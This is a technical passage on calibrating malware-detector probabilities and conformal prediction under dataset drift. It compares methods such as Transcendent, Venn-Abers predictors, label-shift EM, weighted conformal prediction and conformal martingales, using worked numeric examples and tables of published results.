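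The results also depend on what the threshold search optimizes. In another test, Barbero and colleagues searched for thresholds that rejected as few predictions as possible while keeping F1 at 0.8 or more on the calibration data. These thresholds kept the rejection rate below 10% throughout the four years but accepted more wrong predictions. The p-values were computed as before, so the change came from the thresholds.

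*Transcendent Code (Fork)*, the PyPI documentation for a modified version of the code, shows that there are many choices for the Drebin and Marvin data. One example uses quartiles of correct predictions. Another raises F1 among accepted predictions and lowers it among rejected ones, while rejecting at most 25%. The quickest way to lower F1 among rejected predictions is to reject no malware that the detector has caught, which could explain the zeros in the Android results.

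#### Adding conformal confidence

Barbero and colleagues also set thresholds on conformal confidence. Using these together with credibility raised F1 on accepted predictions from 0.762 to 0.887 in the inductive version and changed it by no more than 0.012 in the other two versions. They suggest that the confidence thresholds restore some of the information lost by calibrating on a small part of the data.

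Another possible reason is their nonconformity measure for SVMs, which doesn't depend on which side of the boundary an app is on. If they also used it for the class that was not predicted, an app far from the boundary would get a high p-value for both classes. In the nine-app example, an app with a score of 10 would have a credibility of 1 and a conformal confidence of 0. A minimum conformal confidence would then reject apps with extreme scores, which a minimum probability can't do.

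This would be a real difference between the methods, although it comes from an odd way of measuring fit to the other class. An engineer could get the same effect by setting both an upper and a lower limit on the score.

### A comparison with similar rejection rates

Herzog and colleagues' study of malware detectors comes close to testing the ranking argument. They ran Drebin's SVM and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, with and without Transcendent's p-values. Every method set its thresholds by the same rule, which needed no labels and aimed to reject a fixed number of apps a month. The table gives results for 200 new labels and about 200 rejections a month, using the inductive version of Transcendent. Excess area measures ranking errors, and lower is better.

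| Data and detector | Measure | F1 | Excess area × 100 | F1 after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, SVM | Distance from boundary | 28.7% | 5.43 | 22.8% |
| Hypercube, SVM | Credibility | 30.1% | 5.40 | 33.3% |
| Hypercube, DeepDrebin | Softmax confidence | 35.4% | 4.69 | 31.1% |
| Hypercube, DeepDrebin | Credibility | 34.7% | 4.92 | 38.1% |
| Transcendent data, SVM | Distance from boundary | 81.0% | 1.14 | 83.0% |
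| Transcendent data, SVM | Credibility | 80.7% | 1.39 | 84.9% |
| Transcendent data, DeepDrebin | Softmax confidence | 87.3% | 0.91 | 91.0% |
| Transcendent data, DeepDrebin | Credibility | 87.0% | 1.08 | 89.3% |

Credibility ranked errors almost exactly as well as distance from the boundary for the SVM on Hypercube, and somewhat worse in the other three comparisons. But on Hypercube, rejecting apps by credibility raised F1, while rejecting them by the detector's own confidence lowered it. The SVM rejected about 4.9% of apps there with either measure, so the number of rejections doesn't explain the difference.

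The comparison is not perfectly matched because the detectors learned from different apps. Herzog and colleagues used each measure to choose which apps analysts would label, except that they used credibility from the cross-conformal version for both conformal versions. The inductive version also trained its classifier on less data because it held some out for calibration.

Credibility can still affect F1 differently because Herzog and colleagues applied one threshold to both predicted labels. P-values preserve the order of apps within each label, but not between labels. For example, benign calibration scores might have mean −4 and standard deviation 1, while malicious ones have mean 2 and standard deviation 2.

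| App | Score | Label | Confidence from the example sigmoid | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First app | 1 | Malicious | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Second app | −2 | Benign | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Rejection by confidence starts with the app labelled malicious, because its score is nearer the boundary. Rejection by credibility starts with the app labelled benign, because benign apps rarely score as high as −2, while malicious apps often score below 1. If both apps are malicious, rejection by credibility keeps the one the detector caught and rejects the one it missed.

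Herzog and colleagues explain that the change in F1 depends on which predicted label a measure flags as uncertain, since a measure that flags only "benign" predictions never rejects malware the classifier has caught. They do not report how many predictions of each label credibility rejected, so this explanation of the Hypercube results is an inference. If it is right, p-values have a practical advantage when an operator wants a single threshold, though separate confidence thresholds for the two labels could provide the same benefit.

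The advantage is also much smaller on the data from Barbero and colleagues' study. With credibility, F1 after rejection was 1.9 points higher than with distance from the boundary for the SVM, but 1.7 points lower than with softmax confidence for DeepDrebin. These detectors received new labels every month and rejected only about 5% of apps, so the differences could be larger for a classifier that goes four years without an update.

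Credibility's ability to rank errors declined at least as much as that of ordinary confidence. With 400 labels a month on Hypercube, the failure AUROC of DeepDrebin's ordinary confidence fell from 0.72 in the first six months to 0.65 in the last six, while that of credibility from the cross-conformal version fell from 0.71 to 0.61.

### Choosing a better nonconformity measure

A p-value can rank apps differently from a probability if its nonconformity measure uses something other than the classifier's score. Barbero and colleagues illustrate eight measures for various classifiers, six of which are the classifier's own margin, vote share or probability. One of the other two is the distance from a class's centre, and the other uses an SVM trained on the features that a neural network computes just before its output.

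In *DREAM* (2024), He, Lei and colleagues likewise describe Transcendent as comparing the classifier's uncertainty about a new example with its uncertainty about calibration examples that received the same label. If the classifier is confidently wrong, this comparison relies on misleading uncertainty values.

#### Disagreement between networks

Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) tried other measures of uncertainty in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*. They took several neural networks trained on the same task and calculated nonconformity from all their outputs. For two classes, the entropy of a probability $p$ is

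$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. One measure is the entropy of the networks' average probability. Another is the average of their separate entropies. Subtracting the average entropy from the entropy of the average gives a measure of how much the networks disagree.

Suppose two networks both give one file a 0.70 probability of being malicious, but give a second file 0.95 and 0.45. The average probability is 0.70 for both files, with an entropy of 0.61. Subtracting the average of the two networks' entropies from 0.61 measures their disagreement. That average is 0.61 for the first file and 0.44 for the second, so the disagreement is 0 for the first and 0.17 for the second. A measure of disagreement therefore separates two files that a threshold on the average probability would treat alike.

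Yumlembam and colleagues tested these measures on a collection made up mainly of packed malware, whose contents are compressed or encrypted to hide them from analysis. Barbero and colleagues' approach, with probability-based nonconformity, had an incorrect acceptance rate of 22.8%, compared with 16% for the new method. Both methods used conformal p-values, so the improvement is not evidence that p-values are better than probabilities.

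The new method also changed the threshold search to maximize the harmonic mean of the share of correct predictions accepted and the share of wrong predictions rejected, instead of fixing a rejection rate. The harmonic mean of two rates $a$ and $b$ is $2ab/(a+b)$, which is low if either rate is low. Accepting 90% of correct predictions and rejecting 50% of wrong ones gives 0.64, while 75% for both gives 0.75. The reported improvement therefore reflects both the new uncertainty measure and the new threshold search.

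Yumlembam and colleagues report especially good results from the average entropy and the entropy of the average. With two classes, the entropy of the average falls steadily as the networks' combined confidence rises. Among files with the same predicted label, a p-value based on it therefore gives the same ranking as the combined confidence. Any benefit from this measure must come from using several networks or from the thresholds. The average entropy can give a different ranking because it also depends on how the networks' outputs differ from one another.

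Their other results suggest that improving the classifier's probabilities is worthwhile even with conformal methods. Calibrating the classifiers' outputs reduced the acceptance of wrong predictions across various techniques. The group of networks also did better under shift than PriorNet, a single network trained to estimate its own uncertainty. Yumlembam and colleagues suspect this is because PriorNet's training relies on examples of unfamiliar data.

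#### Distance from known examples

A p-value based on distance can reveal changes that a classifier's score ignores, such as a new server that has zero weight in Drebin's SVM. Suppose the nonconformity measure counts the features by which an app differs from its nearest benign training app, including features that were not in the training data. If only 3 of 99 benign calibration apps differ by at least 20 features, a malicious app that differs by exactly 20 gets a p-value of 0.04 for "benign", whatever its SVM score.

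A harmless app built with a new programming library may also differ by 20 features, and it would get the same p-value. The operator wants to know whether an app's label is wrong, but distance only shows that the app is unusual. Malware mislabeled "benign" would get a high p-value for that label if it differed from harmless apps in only a few features.

One measure for decision trees is how often a new file reaches the same final branch of a tree as known members of a class. The modified version of Transcendent uses such a measure for classifiers with more than two classes. Two files can get the same share of votes for a class but reach different final branches, so this measure can distinguish files that have the same probability.

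For CADE, Herzog and colleagues ranked the same predictions by distance from the class centres and by softmax confidence. For HCC, they compared softmax confidence with a measure based on the labelled apps nearest to the new one. The table gives the excess area × 100 with 200 labels a month.

| Data | CADE, distance | CADE, softmax | HCC, nearby apps | HCC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | 7.77 | 7.45 | 6.32 | 5.95 |
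| AndroZoo | 4.79 | 4.58 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| APIGraph | 1.64 | 3.25 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| Transcendent data | 4.06 | 4.56 | 3.44 | 1.98 |

Distance ranked errors better in three of the eight comparisons. It helped CADE most on APIGraph, where softmax confidence tended to rank wrong predictions above right ones. But on the Transcendent data, HCC's measure based on nearby apps was much worse than its softmax confidence. These measures were not conformal p-values, but converting distances to p-values for each class would keep the order of apps with the same predicted label if the distance is measured to that class.

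A distance measure can also be poorly matched to the classifier it is supposed to check. He et al. make this criticism of CADE, which learns its distances separately from the classifier and may therefore miss changes in the patterns the classifier relies on. Their own detector, DREAM, learns to reconstruct malware from a compressed description of its behaviour, such as remote control or hidden downloads. If the classifier's predictions for the original and the reconstruction differ, DREAM treats the file as likely to have drifted.

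He et al. mainly tested detectors on malware families missing from the training data, using two collections and three classifiers. DREAM's AUROC was on average 11.5% higher than Transcendent's, 12.0% higher than CADE's and 13.6% higher than HCC's measure achieved. CADE and HCC, which measure a file's distance from known examples, did no better on average than Transcendent's p-values.

#### The examples used for comparison

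Even a suitable measure needs calibration examples that represent the apps an operator will see. DroidEvolver, the detector that retrained itself on its own labels, used a measure very similar to credibility. For each of its five models, it took a small stored sample of apps with the same label and calculated the share that scored higher than the new app. If this share fell outside a set range, it treated the app as drifting.

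In every period of Barbero and colleagues' test, DroidEvolver rejected more correct predictions than it kept. They suggest that the stored sample was too small to represent the range of apps. A single calibration split can have a milder form of this problem, since its p-values depend on which apps happen to be held out. The cross-conformal version reduces this dependence by using ten calibration sets.

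## Corrections to probabilities and conformal guarantees under shift

Corrections that avoid new labels have to assume one kind of shift, and they can make matters worse when a different kind has occurred.

### Estimating the new class proportions

Under label shift, a frozen sigmoid is wrong only in its $B$, and an engineer who knows the new share of malicious apps can correct it. An algorithm that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, usually called EM (expectation-maximization), estimates this share from unlabelled apps. It starts from the old proportions $p_k$ and repeats two steps:

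$$q(k\mid x)=\frac{\frac{q_k}{p_k}\,p(k\mid x)}{\sum_j\frac{q_j}{p_j}\,p(j\mid x)},\qquad q_k\leftarrow\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q(k\mid x_i)$$

The left-hand step adjusts every app's probabilities to the current estimate $q_k$ of the new proportions. The right-hand step averages the adjusted probabilities over the $N$ new apps to get a better estimate.

Suppose a detector calibrated on equal classes gives every app a probability of malice of either 0.9 or 0.1, and malware then falls to 10% of apps. The detector now gives 18% of apps a probability of 0.9. Starting from 0.5, repeated updates move the estimated share of malware to 0.244, 0.162 and 0.132, until it settles at the correct 0.1. The adjusted probabilities settle at 0.5 for apps originally given 0.9 and 0.012 for those given 0.1.

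Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that the likelihood EM maximizes is concave, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a poor local solution. In their experiments, EM's accuracy depended strongly on how the original probabilities were calibrated. On CIFAR-10 photos with severely altered class proportions, the median squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old proportions was 0.0080 without calibration and 0.0069 after temperature scaling. Adding an adjustable constant for each class reduced it to 0.0002. Temperature scaling alone has no such constants, so its average probability for a class can differ from the class's actual share, and EM treats the difference as a shift.

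With two classes, temperature scaling plus these constants is Platt scaling. Platt's fit makes the average probability match the class share almost exactly, so it suits this correction well. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier must be reasonably accurate on the new data, a condition later papers rarely mention.

The correction fails when malware starts to look different. In the earlier drift example, the scores of malicious apps end up with the same distribution as those of benign apps. If 10% of new apps are malicious, the scores look as if every app were benign, and with enough data EM estimates the share of malware as zero. The correction then lowers each app's probability of being malicious towards zero, although the correct value is 0.1.

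In Afrin and Shihab's tests with language-model graders, EM lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 under artificially created pure label shift, about a third of the improvement possible with the true class proportions. But when they moved a fitted sigmoid between real domains and applied EM, the result was worse than the raw probabilities in 49% of cases.

### Reweighting for a new mix of inputs

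For covariate shift, an engineer can refit the sigmoid on the old labelled apps while giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. The weight of an app is the ratio of its new to its old probability density, and it multiplies the app's term in the log-loss:

$$F_w(A,B)=-\sum_i w(x_i)\left[t_i\ln p_i+(1-t_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

In the earlier example, apps with a score of −2 went from 90% tools and 10% games to 10% tools and 90% games. Each old tool therefore gets a weight of 1/9 and each old game a weight of 9. The weighted share of malicious apps among the old apps is then 8.2%, the correct value for the new ones.

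The price is a smaller effective sample. A common estimate of its size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 900 tools and 100 games, this gives 123, so the weighted fit is about as uncertain as a fit to 123 equally weighted apps.

Engineers rarely know the densities, but they can train another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two sets are the same size and this classifier gives an input a probability $c$ of being new, the estimated weight is $c/(1-c)$. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies such weights to Platt scaling and temperature scaling.

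The method needs old examples of every kind of input that occurs in the new data. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) assumes the weights have an upper limit but acknowledges that they may not. If a new malware campaign contacts a server that no old app contacted, there is no old app to give more weight. Leaving the server out of the features gives the new apps ordinary weights, but then the label that goes with those features has changed, and reweighting cannot correct that.

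Afrin and Shihab found that weighting helped in an artificial test but not between real domains, where overlap was missing. In the artificial test, which they designed so that weighting had to matter, estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, matching the result with exact weights. Between real domains, the classifier that told old questions from new ones was nearly always perfect, and it identified no old questions that resembled the new ones more than the rest did. After Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights, the remaining ones were almost equal, and the weighted sigmoid did no better than the unweighted one.

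### Refitting on fresh labels

Fresh labels remove the need to assume a particular kind of shift. The table compares the corrections that Afrin and Shihab tested on the same 448 transfers between domains. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement over the raw probabilities, whose average Brier score was 0.414.

| Correction | Labels from the new domain | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
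|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from the old domain | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same with importance weights | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same with EM for label shift | 0 | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature from the old domain | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature from the seven other domains together | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling on new labels | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature on new labels | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |

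Temperature scaling did better than Platt scaling throughout, probably because one parameter is easier to fit than two when labels are few. The graders were badly overconfident in most domains, so moving their probabilities towards 0.5 usually helped, even when the temperature was old. A classifier whose errors differ more between domains might benefit less.

When the raw probabilities were better, a Platt sigmoid fitted on the old domain had less to correct. With four stronger graders, the old sigmoid worsened the average Brier score by 0.018, while refitting on 16 new labels improved it by 0.118. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, the old sigmoid worsened the score by 0.052 and refitting improved it by 0.052.

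Sixteen labels may be far too few for a malware detector, because most apps have probabilities near 0 or 1 and their labels say little about $B$. If the slope is already right, the standard error of $B$ after $n$ labels is roughly

$$\text{SE}(B)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\overline{p(1-p)}}}$$

where the bar denotes an average over the labelled apps. A standard error of 0.5 still leaves the odds uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 either way. Reaching it takes 16 labels if every app has a probability of 0.5. With randomly chosen apps from the earlier detector, whose scores average −4 and 4, it takes about 230. Fitting the slope as well takes more.

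Labelling only apps near the boundary takes less work, but it can't reveal confident errors. To check "benign" predictions with a probability of 0.98, an analyst has to label some of those apps. Ten are enough to expose a large error. If only 65% of such apps are now harmless, the chance that all ten turn out harmless is 1.3%. To confirm with 95% confidence that no more than 2% are malicious, the analyst has to label about 150 and find none malicious.

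A refitted sigmoid is right only until the data change again, and it still gives apps with equal scores equal probabilities. Roschewitz and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no labels from the new domain. Their method calculates a separate temperature for each image from the energy of its logits. The engineer fits the method using images from the original domain and a collection of unrelated images. It can help only when the shift changes the energy in a similar way to the unrelated images.

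### Venn-Abers predictors

Venn-Abers predictors replace the sigmoid with isotonic regression, which fits the best step function that never decreases. The fit follows the labels where they already rise with the score, but if a benign app scores above a malicious one, it averages neighbouring labels until the decrease disappears. In the test on the Marvin collection, Deo and colleagues found that isotonic regression followed the observed shares of benign apps much more closely than Platt scaling did.

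The version in Vovk, Petej and Fedorova's *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* fits two step functions for every new app. It adds the app to the held-out calibration examples with the label benign, fits a step function, and reads off $p_0$, the probability of malice at the app's score. It then repeats the fit with the app labeled malicious to get $p_1$. If changing this one label changes the probability a lot, the calibration data provide little information about that score.

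An operator who needs one number can merge the pair:

$$p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}$$

This value minimizes the largest possible extra log-loss relative to whichever member of the pair is correct. The table shows the method applied to the earlier example, which has nine calibration apps per class. The malicious apps score between 2.0 and 4.5, and the benign ones between −4.5 and −2.0.

| Score | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Merged | Example sigmoid |
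|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2.1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.985 |
| 3.1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.000 |

A score of 1 lies in the gap between the classes, where there are no calibration apps, so the added label alone determines the result and the merged probability is 0.5. Merged probabilities also cannot exceed $(N_++1)/(N_++2)$, where $N_+$ is the number of malicious calibration apps. Here that limit is 0.91. Platt used the same value as a target, but his sigmoid can exceed it.

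#### What the pair guarantees

Vovk and colleagues prove that one member of the pair is perfectly calibrated if the calibration examples and the new one are drawn independently from the same distribution. Deo and colleagues concede that there is no practical way to tell which one it is. In the proof, the calibrated member is $p_1$ if the app is malicious and $p_0$ if it is benign, so picking it requires knowing the label. This matters little when the two numbers are close, because either can be used, but a pair of 0 and 1 gives the operator no usable probability.

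Turning conformal p-values into probabilities also gives up their automatic guarantee. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2018), in *From conformal to probabilistic prediction*, make the conversion by comparing how often each p-value occurs among unlabelled test objects with how often it would occur among members of the class. On handwritten digits, this gave a lower log-loss than Platt scaling (0.050 against 0.064), but they shuffled the digits before splitting them, so the test involved no shift.

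#### An ordinary score with a new cause

The values $p_0$ and $p_1$ depend only on an app's score and the calibration examples. Deo and colleagues write that a wide gap between them typically means that the app is unusual compared with the training data, but in the table the gap is narrowest at a score of 20, the score farthest from every calibration app.

A drifted app with an ordinary score does not widen the gap either, because the gap measures how much calibration data there is around a score, not whether those data still apply. For example, the malicious app whose new server has zero weight in Drebin's SVM scores −2. If both fits average over 1,000 calibration apps around that score, 18 of them malicious, the pair is 18/1,001 and 19/1,001, or 0.018 and 0.019, for this app and for any harmless one with the same score. If the new campaign has raised the true share of malware at that score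 to 35%, both probabilities are too low by about 0.33, while the gap between them is 0.001.

### Prescience and the cost of an analyst's time

Deo and colleagues built Prescience to tell operators when a malware detector has become outdated. They trained three classifiers on 23,191 Android apps, calibrated them on another 11,595, and tested them on 89,404. They grouped the malicious test apps into 17 quarters, from 2012 to early 2016, by when McAfee first saw each one. For each quarter, they compared the share of malware caught with the average gap $p_1-p_0$ and the average distance of the merged probability from 0.5, neither of which requires labels.

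| Classifier | Correlation of gap with share caught | Correlation of distance from 0.5 with share caught |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −0.87 | 0.88 |
| Extra Trees | −0.92 | 0.90 |
| SVM | −0.91 | 0.92 |

These are rank correlations, so a value of −1 would mean that the quarter with the widest average gap had the lowest share caught, the quarter with the second widest had the second lowest, and so on. The gap was a strong warning sign, but so was the distance from 0.5, which is the confidence minus 0.5. The operator would therefore have had about as good a warning from ordinary confidence, computed from well-calibrated probabilities.

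In the worst quarter, the detector still caught about 76% of the malware. In the earlier drift example, average confidence on malicious apps also falls as the detection rate drops from 98% to 50%, and rises only once the rate drops further. So Prescience's test covers the stage at which confidence is informative. Even at this stage, one quarter in early 2016, when the SVM caught about 90% of the malware, did not fit the trend in either measure. If Deo and colleagues averaged confidence over malware alone, the signal would also be weaker for an operator, who would average over mostly harmless apps.

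Prescience also includes a rule for sending apps to analysts. In its example, investigating a benign app costs 1.5 and investigating a malicious one costs 1. Treating a benign app as malicious costs 3, and treating a malicious app as benign costs 4. If $p$ is the probability that the app is benign, the expected costs are

$$\text{call it malicious: }3p,\qquad\text{call it benign: }4(1-p),\qquad\text{investigate: }1.5p+(1-p)$$

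Investigation is cheapest when $p$ lies between 0.40 and 0.67. (The published equations appear to have the labels of the other two actions swapped.)

The rule can choose the higher-cost action when the stated probability is wrong. With $p=0.982$, calling the app benign has an expected cost of 0.07, and investigating it costs 1.49. After the new campaign, the true probability that such an app is benign is 0.65, so calling it benign costs 1.40 on average, and investigating it costs 1.33. The rule still sends none of these apps to an analyst because it uses the stated 0.982.

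Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention...*, base a similar decision on conformal prediction sets, sending a case to a human when its set contains both labels or neither. On 15 tabular datasets, calibrating each class separately raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points over pooled calibration. They also calculate the break-even cost of a review by dividing the savings per case from avoided errors by the share of cases sent to review. If avoided errors save 0.05 per case and 10% of cases go to a human, each review must cost less than 0.5. The method assumes exchangeable data, so a disguised malicious app can get a set containing only "benign" and never reach a human.

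### Why shift breaks conformal coverage

Conformal coverage depends on exchangeability, which drift breaks by moving new examples towards one end of the nonconformity ranking. In the drift example, if p-values are based on the negated score and the calibration set is a large sample of old malware, a 5% error level excludes "malicious" from the prediction set of every app that scores below 0.71.

| Mean score of malicious apps | Malicious apps whose set includes "malicious" | Lower limit on that share |
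|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 74% | 57% |
| 0 | 36% | 27% |
| −2 | 9% | 8% |
| −4 | 1% | 0% |

The lower limit on coverage comes from the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If only the new apps have shifted, coverage can fall by at most the distance between their old and new distributions. When coverage of malicious apps collapses, coverage over all apps can fall much less. If 10% of apps are malicious and their coverage drops to near zero while benign apps keep their 95%, overall coverage falls only to 86%.

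Barbero and colleagues tested CP-Reject (Linusson and colleagues, 2018), a method built directly on conformal prediction, under drift. It is designed to accept as many predictions in a batch as possible while keeping the expected number of errors below a limit. Barbero and colleagues trained it on a year of Android apps and applied it to the next 24 months, rejecting 15% of each month's predictions. The accepted predictions had about the same F1 as the rejected ones, so rejection helped little. CP-Reject also did poorly on Windows malware. It was much more effective on PDF files, which had drifted little, but rejecting by ordinary probabilities still worked better.

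Barbero and colleagues blame CP-Reject's failure on the violated exchangeability assumption, and the better result on PDF files supports this. But their own method, Transcendent, also used p-values from drifting data and did well. It chose a separate threshold for each predicted label using old labelled apps, and in the Android test it used an SVM where CP-Reject used a random forest. CP-Reject's failure therefore shows that its error limit is unreliable under drift, but p-values may still help decide which predictions to reject.

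### Weighted conformal prediction

Importance weights can restore conformal coverage under covariate shift, as *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) showed. The p-value for a class becomes a weighted share of the calibration examples:

$$p=\frac{w(x_{\text{new}})+\sum_{i:\,\alpha_i\ge\alpha_{\text{new}}}w(x_i)}{w(x_{\text{new}})+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)}$$

With equal weights, the weighted p-value equals the ordinary p-value. Suppose the benign calibration set has 90 tools with a weight of 1/9 each and 10 games with a weight of 9 each. A new game is stranger than all the tools, but two of the ten games are at least as strange. Its ordinary p-value for "benign" is 3/101, or about 0.03, so an operator using a threshold of 0.05 would treat it as an outlier. Its weighted p-value is 27/109, or about 0.25, because it is not unusual among games.

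The effective sample is again much smaller. These 100 calibration apps count as about 12, and no game can get a p-value below 9/109, or 0.083. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that a smaller effective sample makes actual coverage vary more from one calibration set to another. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives a bound on this variation that depends on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared weight minus one, and on the average weight in the part of the new data where weights are highest. A single enormous weight on a very rare kind of input therefore does not make the bound useless. Using a stricter error level than the target gives prediction sets that reach the target coverage for most calibration sets, not only on average over them.

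If a new app is of a kind that was extremely rare in the old data, its weight dominates the formula and its p-value approaches 1 for every class. The prediction set then contains both labels, which correctly reflects the uncertainty. Capping the estimated weights to keep them stable removes this protection.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the weights to label shift, where they depend on the class instead of the input. P-values calibrated separately for each class don't need the weights, because those within a class are equal and cancel. These p-values therefore stay valid if malware rises from one app in twenty to one in five, as long as the malware looks the same as before.

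### Guarantees that weaken with drift

The weights can also be fixed in advance, without estimating any densities. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows how much coverage such a method can lose, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the result as

$$P(\text{true label in set})\ge1-\varepsilon-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_i,\qquad\tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}$$

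Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the data and the distribution after swapping calibration example $i$ with the new example. If the data are exchangeable, every $d_i$ is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

If drift is gradual, older examples have larger $d_i$ and should get less weight. One choice is to multiply the weight by a constant such as 0.99 for each step back in time. If $d_i$ grows by 0.001 per step, a 95% guarantee falls to 45% with 1,000 equally weighted examples. With the decaying weights it falls only to 85%, but the effective sample size drops to about 200.

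This needs a steady supply of recent labels and offers little protection against a malware family that appears suddenly, since no past example resembles it. If that family makes up 5% of all apps and nothing else changes, overall coverage may fall by only a few points even if the prediction sets for that family almost always omit the true label.

### Adjusting the error level from feedback

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) corrects coverage after seeing its own mistakes. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the prediction set at step $t$ missed the true label and 0 if it did not. The error level for the next set is

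$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\gamma(\varepsilon-\text{err}_t)$$

With a target of $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a step size of $\gamma=0.01$, every miss lowers the error level by 0.0095, which makes the next set more inclusive, and every success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one set in 20 misses.

Adding up the updates shows why this works under any shift. Over $T$ steps, the average miss rate differs from the target by exactly

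$$\frac{\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The error level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it drops below 0, the prediction set contains every label and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. After 10,000 steps with these settings, the average miss rate is therefore within one percentage point of 5%.

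The 5% is a long-run average over all apps, so it isn't guaranteed for malicious apps or for any particular month. The sets can also reach it by containing both labels much of the time. The original method's theoretical results for shorter periods relied on knowing the size of the shift, among other assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) introduced a version that doesn't need these assumptions and also adapts when the speed of the shift changes.

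Both versions need the true label after every prediction, which malware analysts can't supply. Treating unreported errors as successes would be dangerous, because each time malware with the prediction set "benign" went unnoticed, the system would raise its allowed error level and exclude the label "malicious" even more readily.

### Betting against the p-values

Conformal p-values can also be used to detect drift without correcting anything. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values of successive examples for their true classes are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) tests this with an imaginary gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and places a bet on each p-value before seeing it, on terms that would be fair without drift. In that case the gambler's capital is a martingale and has at most a 1% chance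 of ever reaching 100, so reaching 100 is strong evidence of drift.

For example, the gambler might always stake a tenth of the capital on the next p-value being 0.05 or less. A win multiplies the capital by 2.9 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9, which averages to 1 when wins occur 5% of the time. Once the drifting malware has a mean score of 2, 26% of malicious apps have p-values of 0.05 or less for "malicious". The capital then typically reaches 100 after about 23 labelled malicious apps, while the detector still catches 84% of malware. If one app in ten is malicious, an analyst would have to label about 230 randomly chosen apps to find that many.

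Vovk separates two kinds of change. P-values calibrated within each class detect a change in what members of a class look like, which he calls concept shift, although that term more often means a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. P-values based only on the labels detect a change in class proportions. On 9,298 handwritten digits in their original order, bets on the digits' appearance raised the capital to about $10^{10}$, mostly during the last 2,007 images, which had originally formed a separate test set. Bets on any violation of exchangeability ended with capital above $10^{18}$, and bets on the labels alone ended higher. Multiplying the capital from the appearance bets by the capital from the label bets gave still stronger evidence, and the product remains a valid test.

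The labels have to come from a random sample of apps. If analysts label only the apps with the least certain predictions, low p-values will be common even without drift, and the betting test will raise false alarms. The test also can't detect a change that doesn't affect the nonconformity scores.

### Data needed and shifts handled

| Method | Data needed from the new period | Shift handled | What defeats it |
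|---|---|---|---|
| EM for class proportions | Unlabelled inputs | Label shift | A change in what a class looks like, or poorly calibrated old probabilities |
| Importance-weighted recalibration | Unlabelled inputs | Covariate shift | Inputs unlike any old ones, or concept shift |
| Refitting $A$ and $B$ | From 16 labels to several hundred | Any shift, on average at each score | Further drift after the refit |
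| Venn-Abers pair | None | None, but shows where calibration data are scarce | Any change in how scores relate to labels |
| P-values calibrated by class | None | Label shift | A change in what a class looks like |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Unlabelled inputs | Covariate shift | Inputs unlike any old ones, or concept shift |
| Conformal prediction with decaying weights | A steady supply of recent labels | Gradual drift | Sudden change |
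| Adaptive conformal inference | The true label after every prediction | Any shift, as a long-run average | Missing or selective labels |
| Conformal martingale | Labels for a random sample | Detects shift but does not correct it | Changes that the nonconformity measure ignores |
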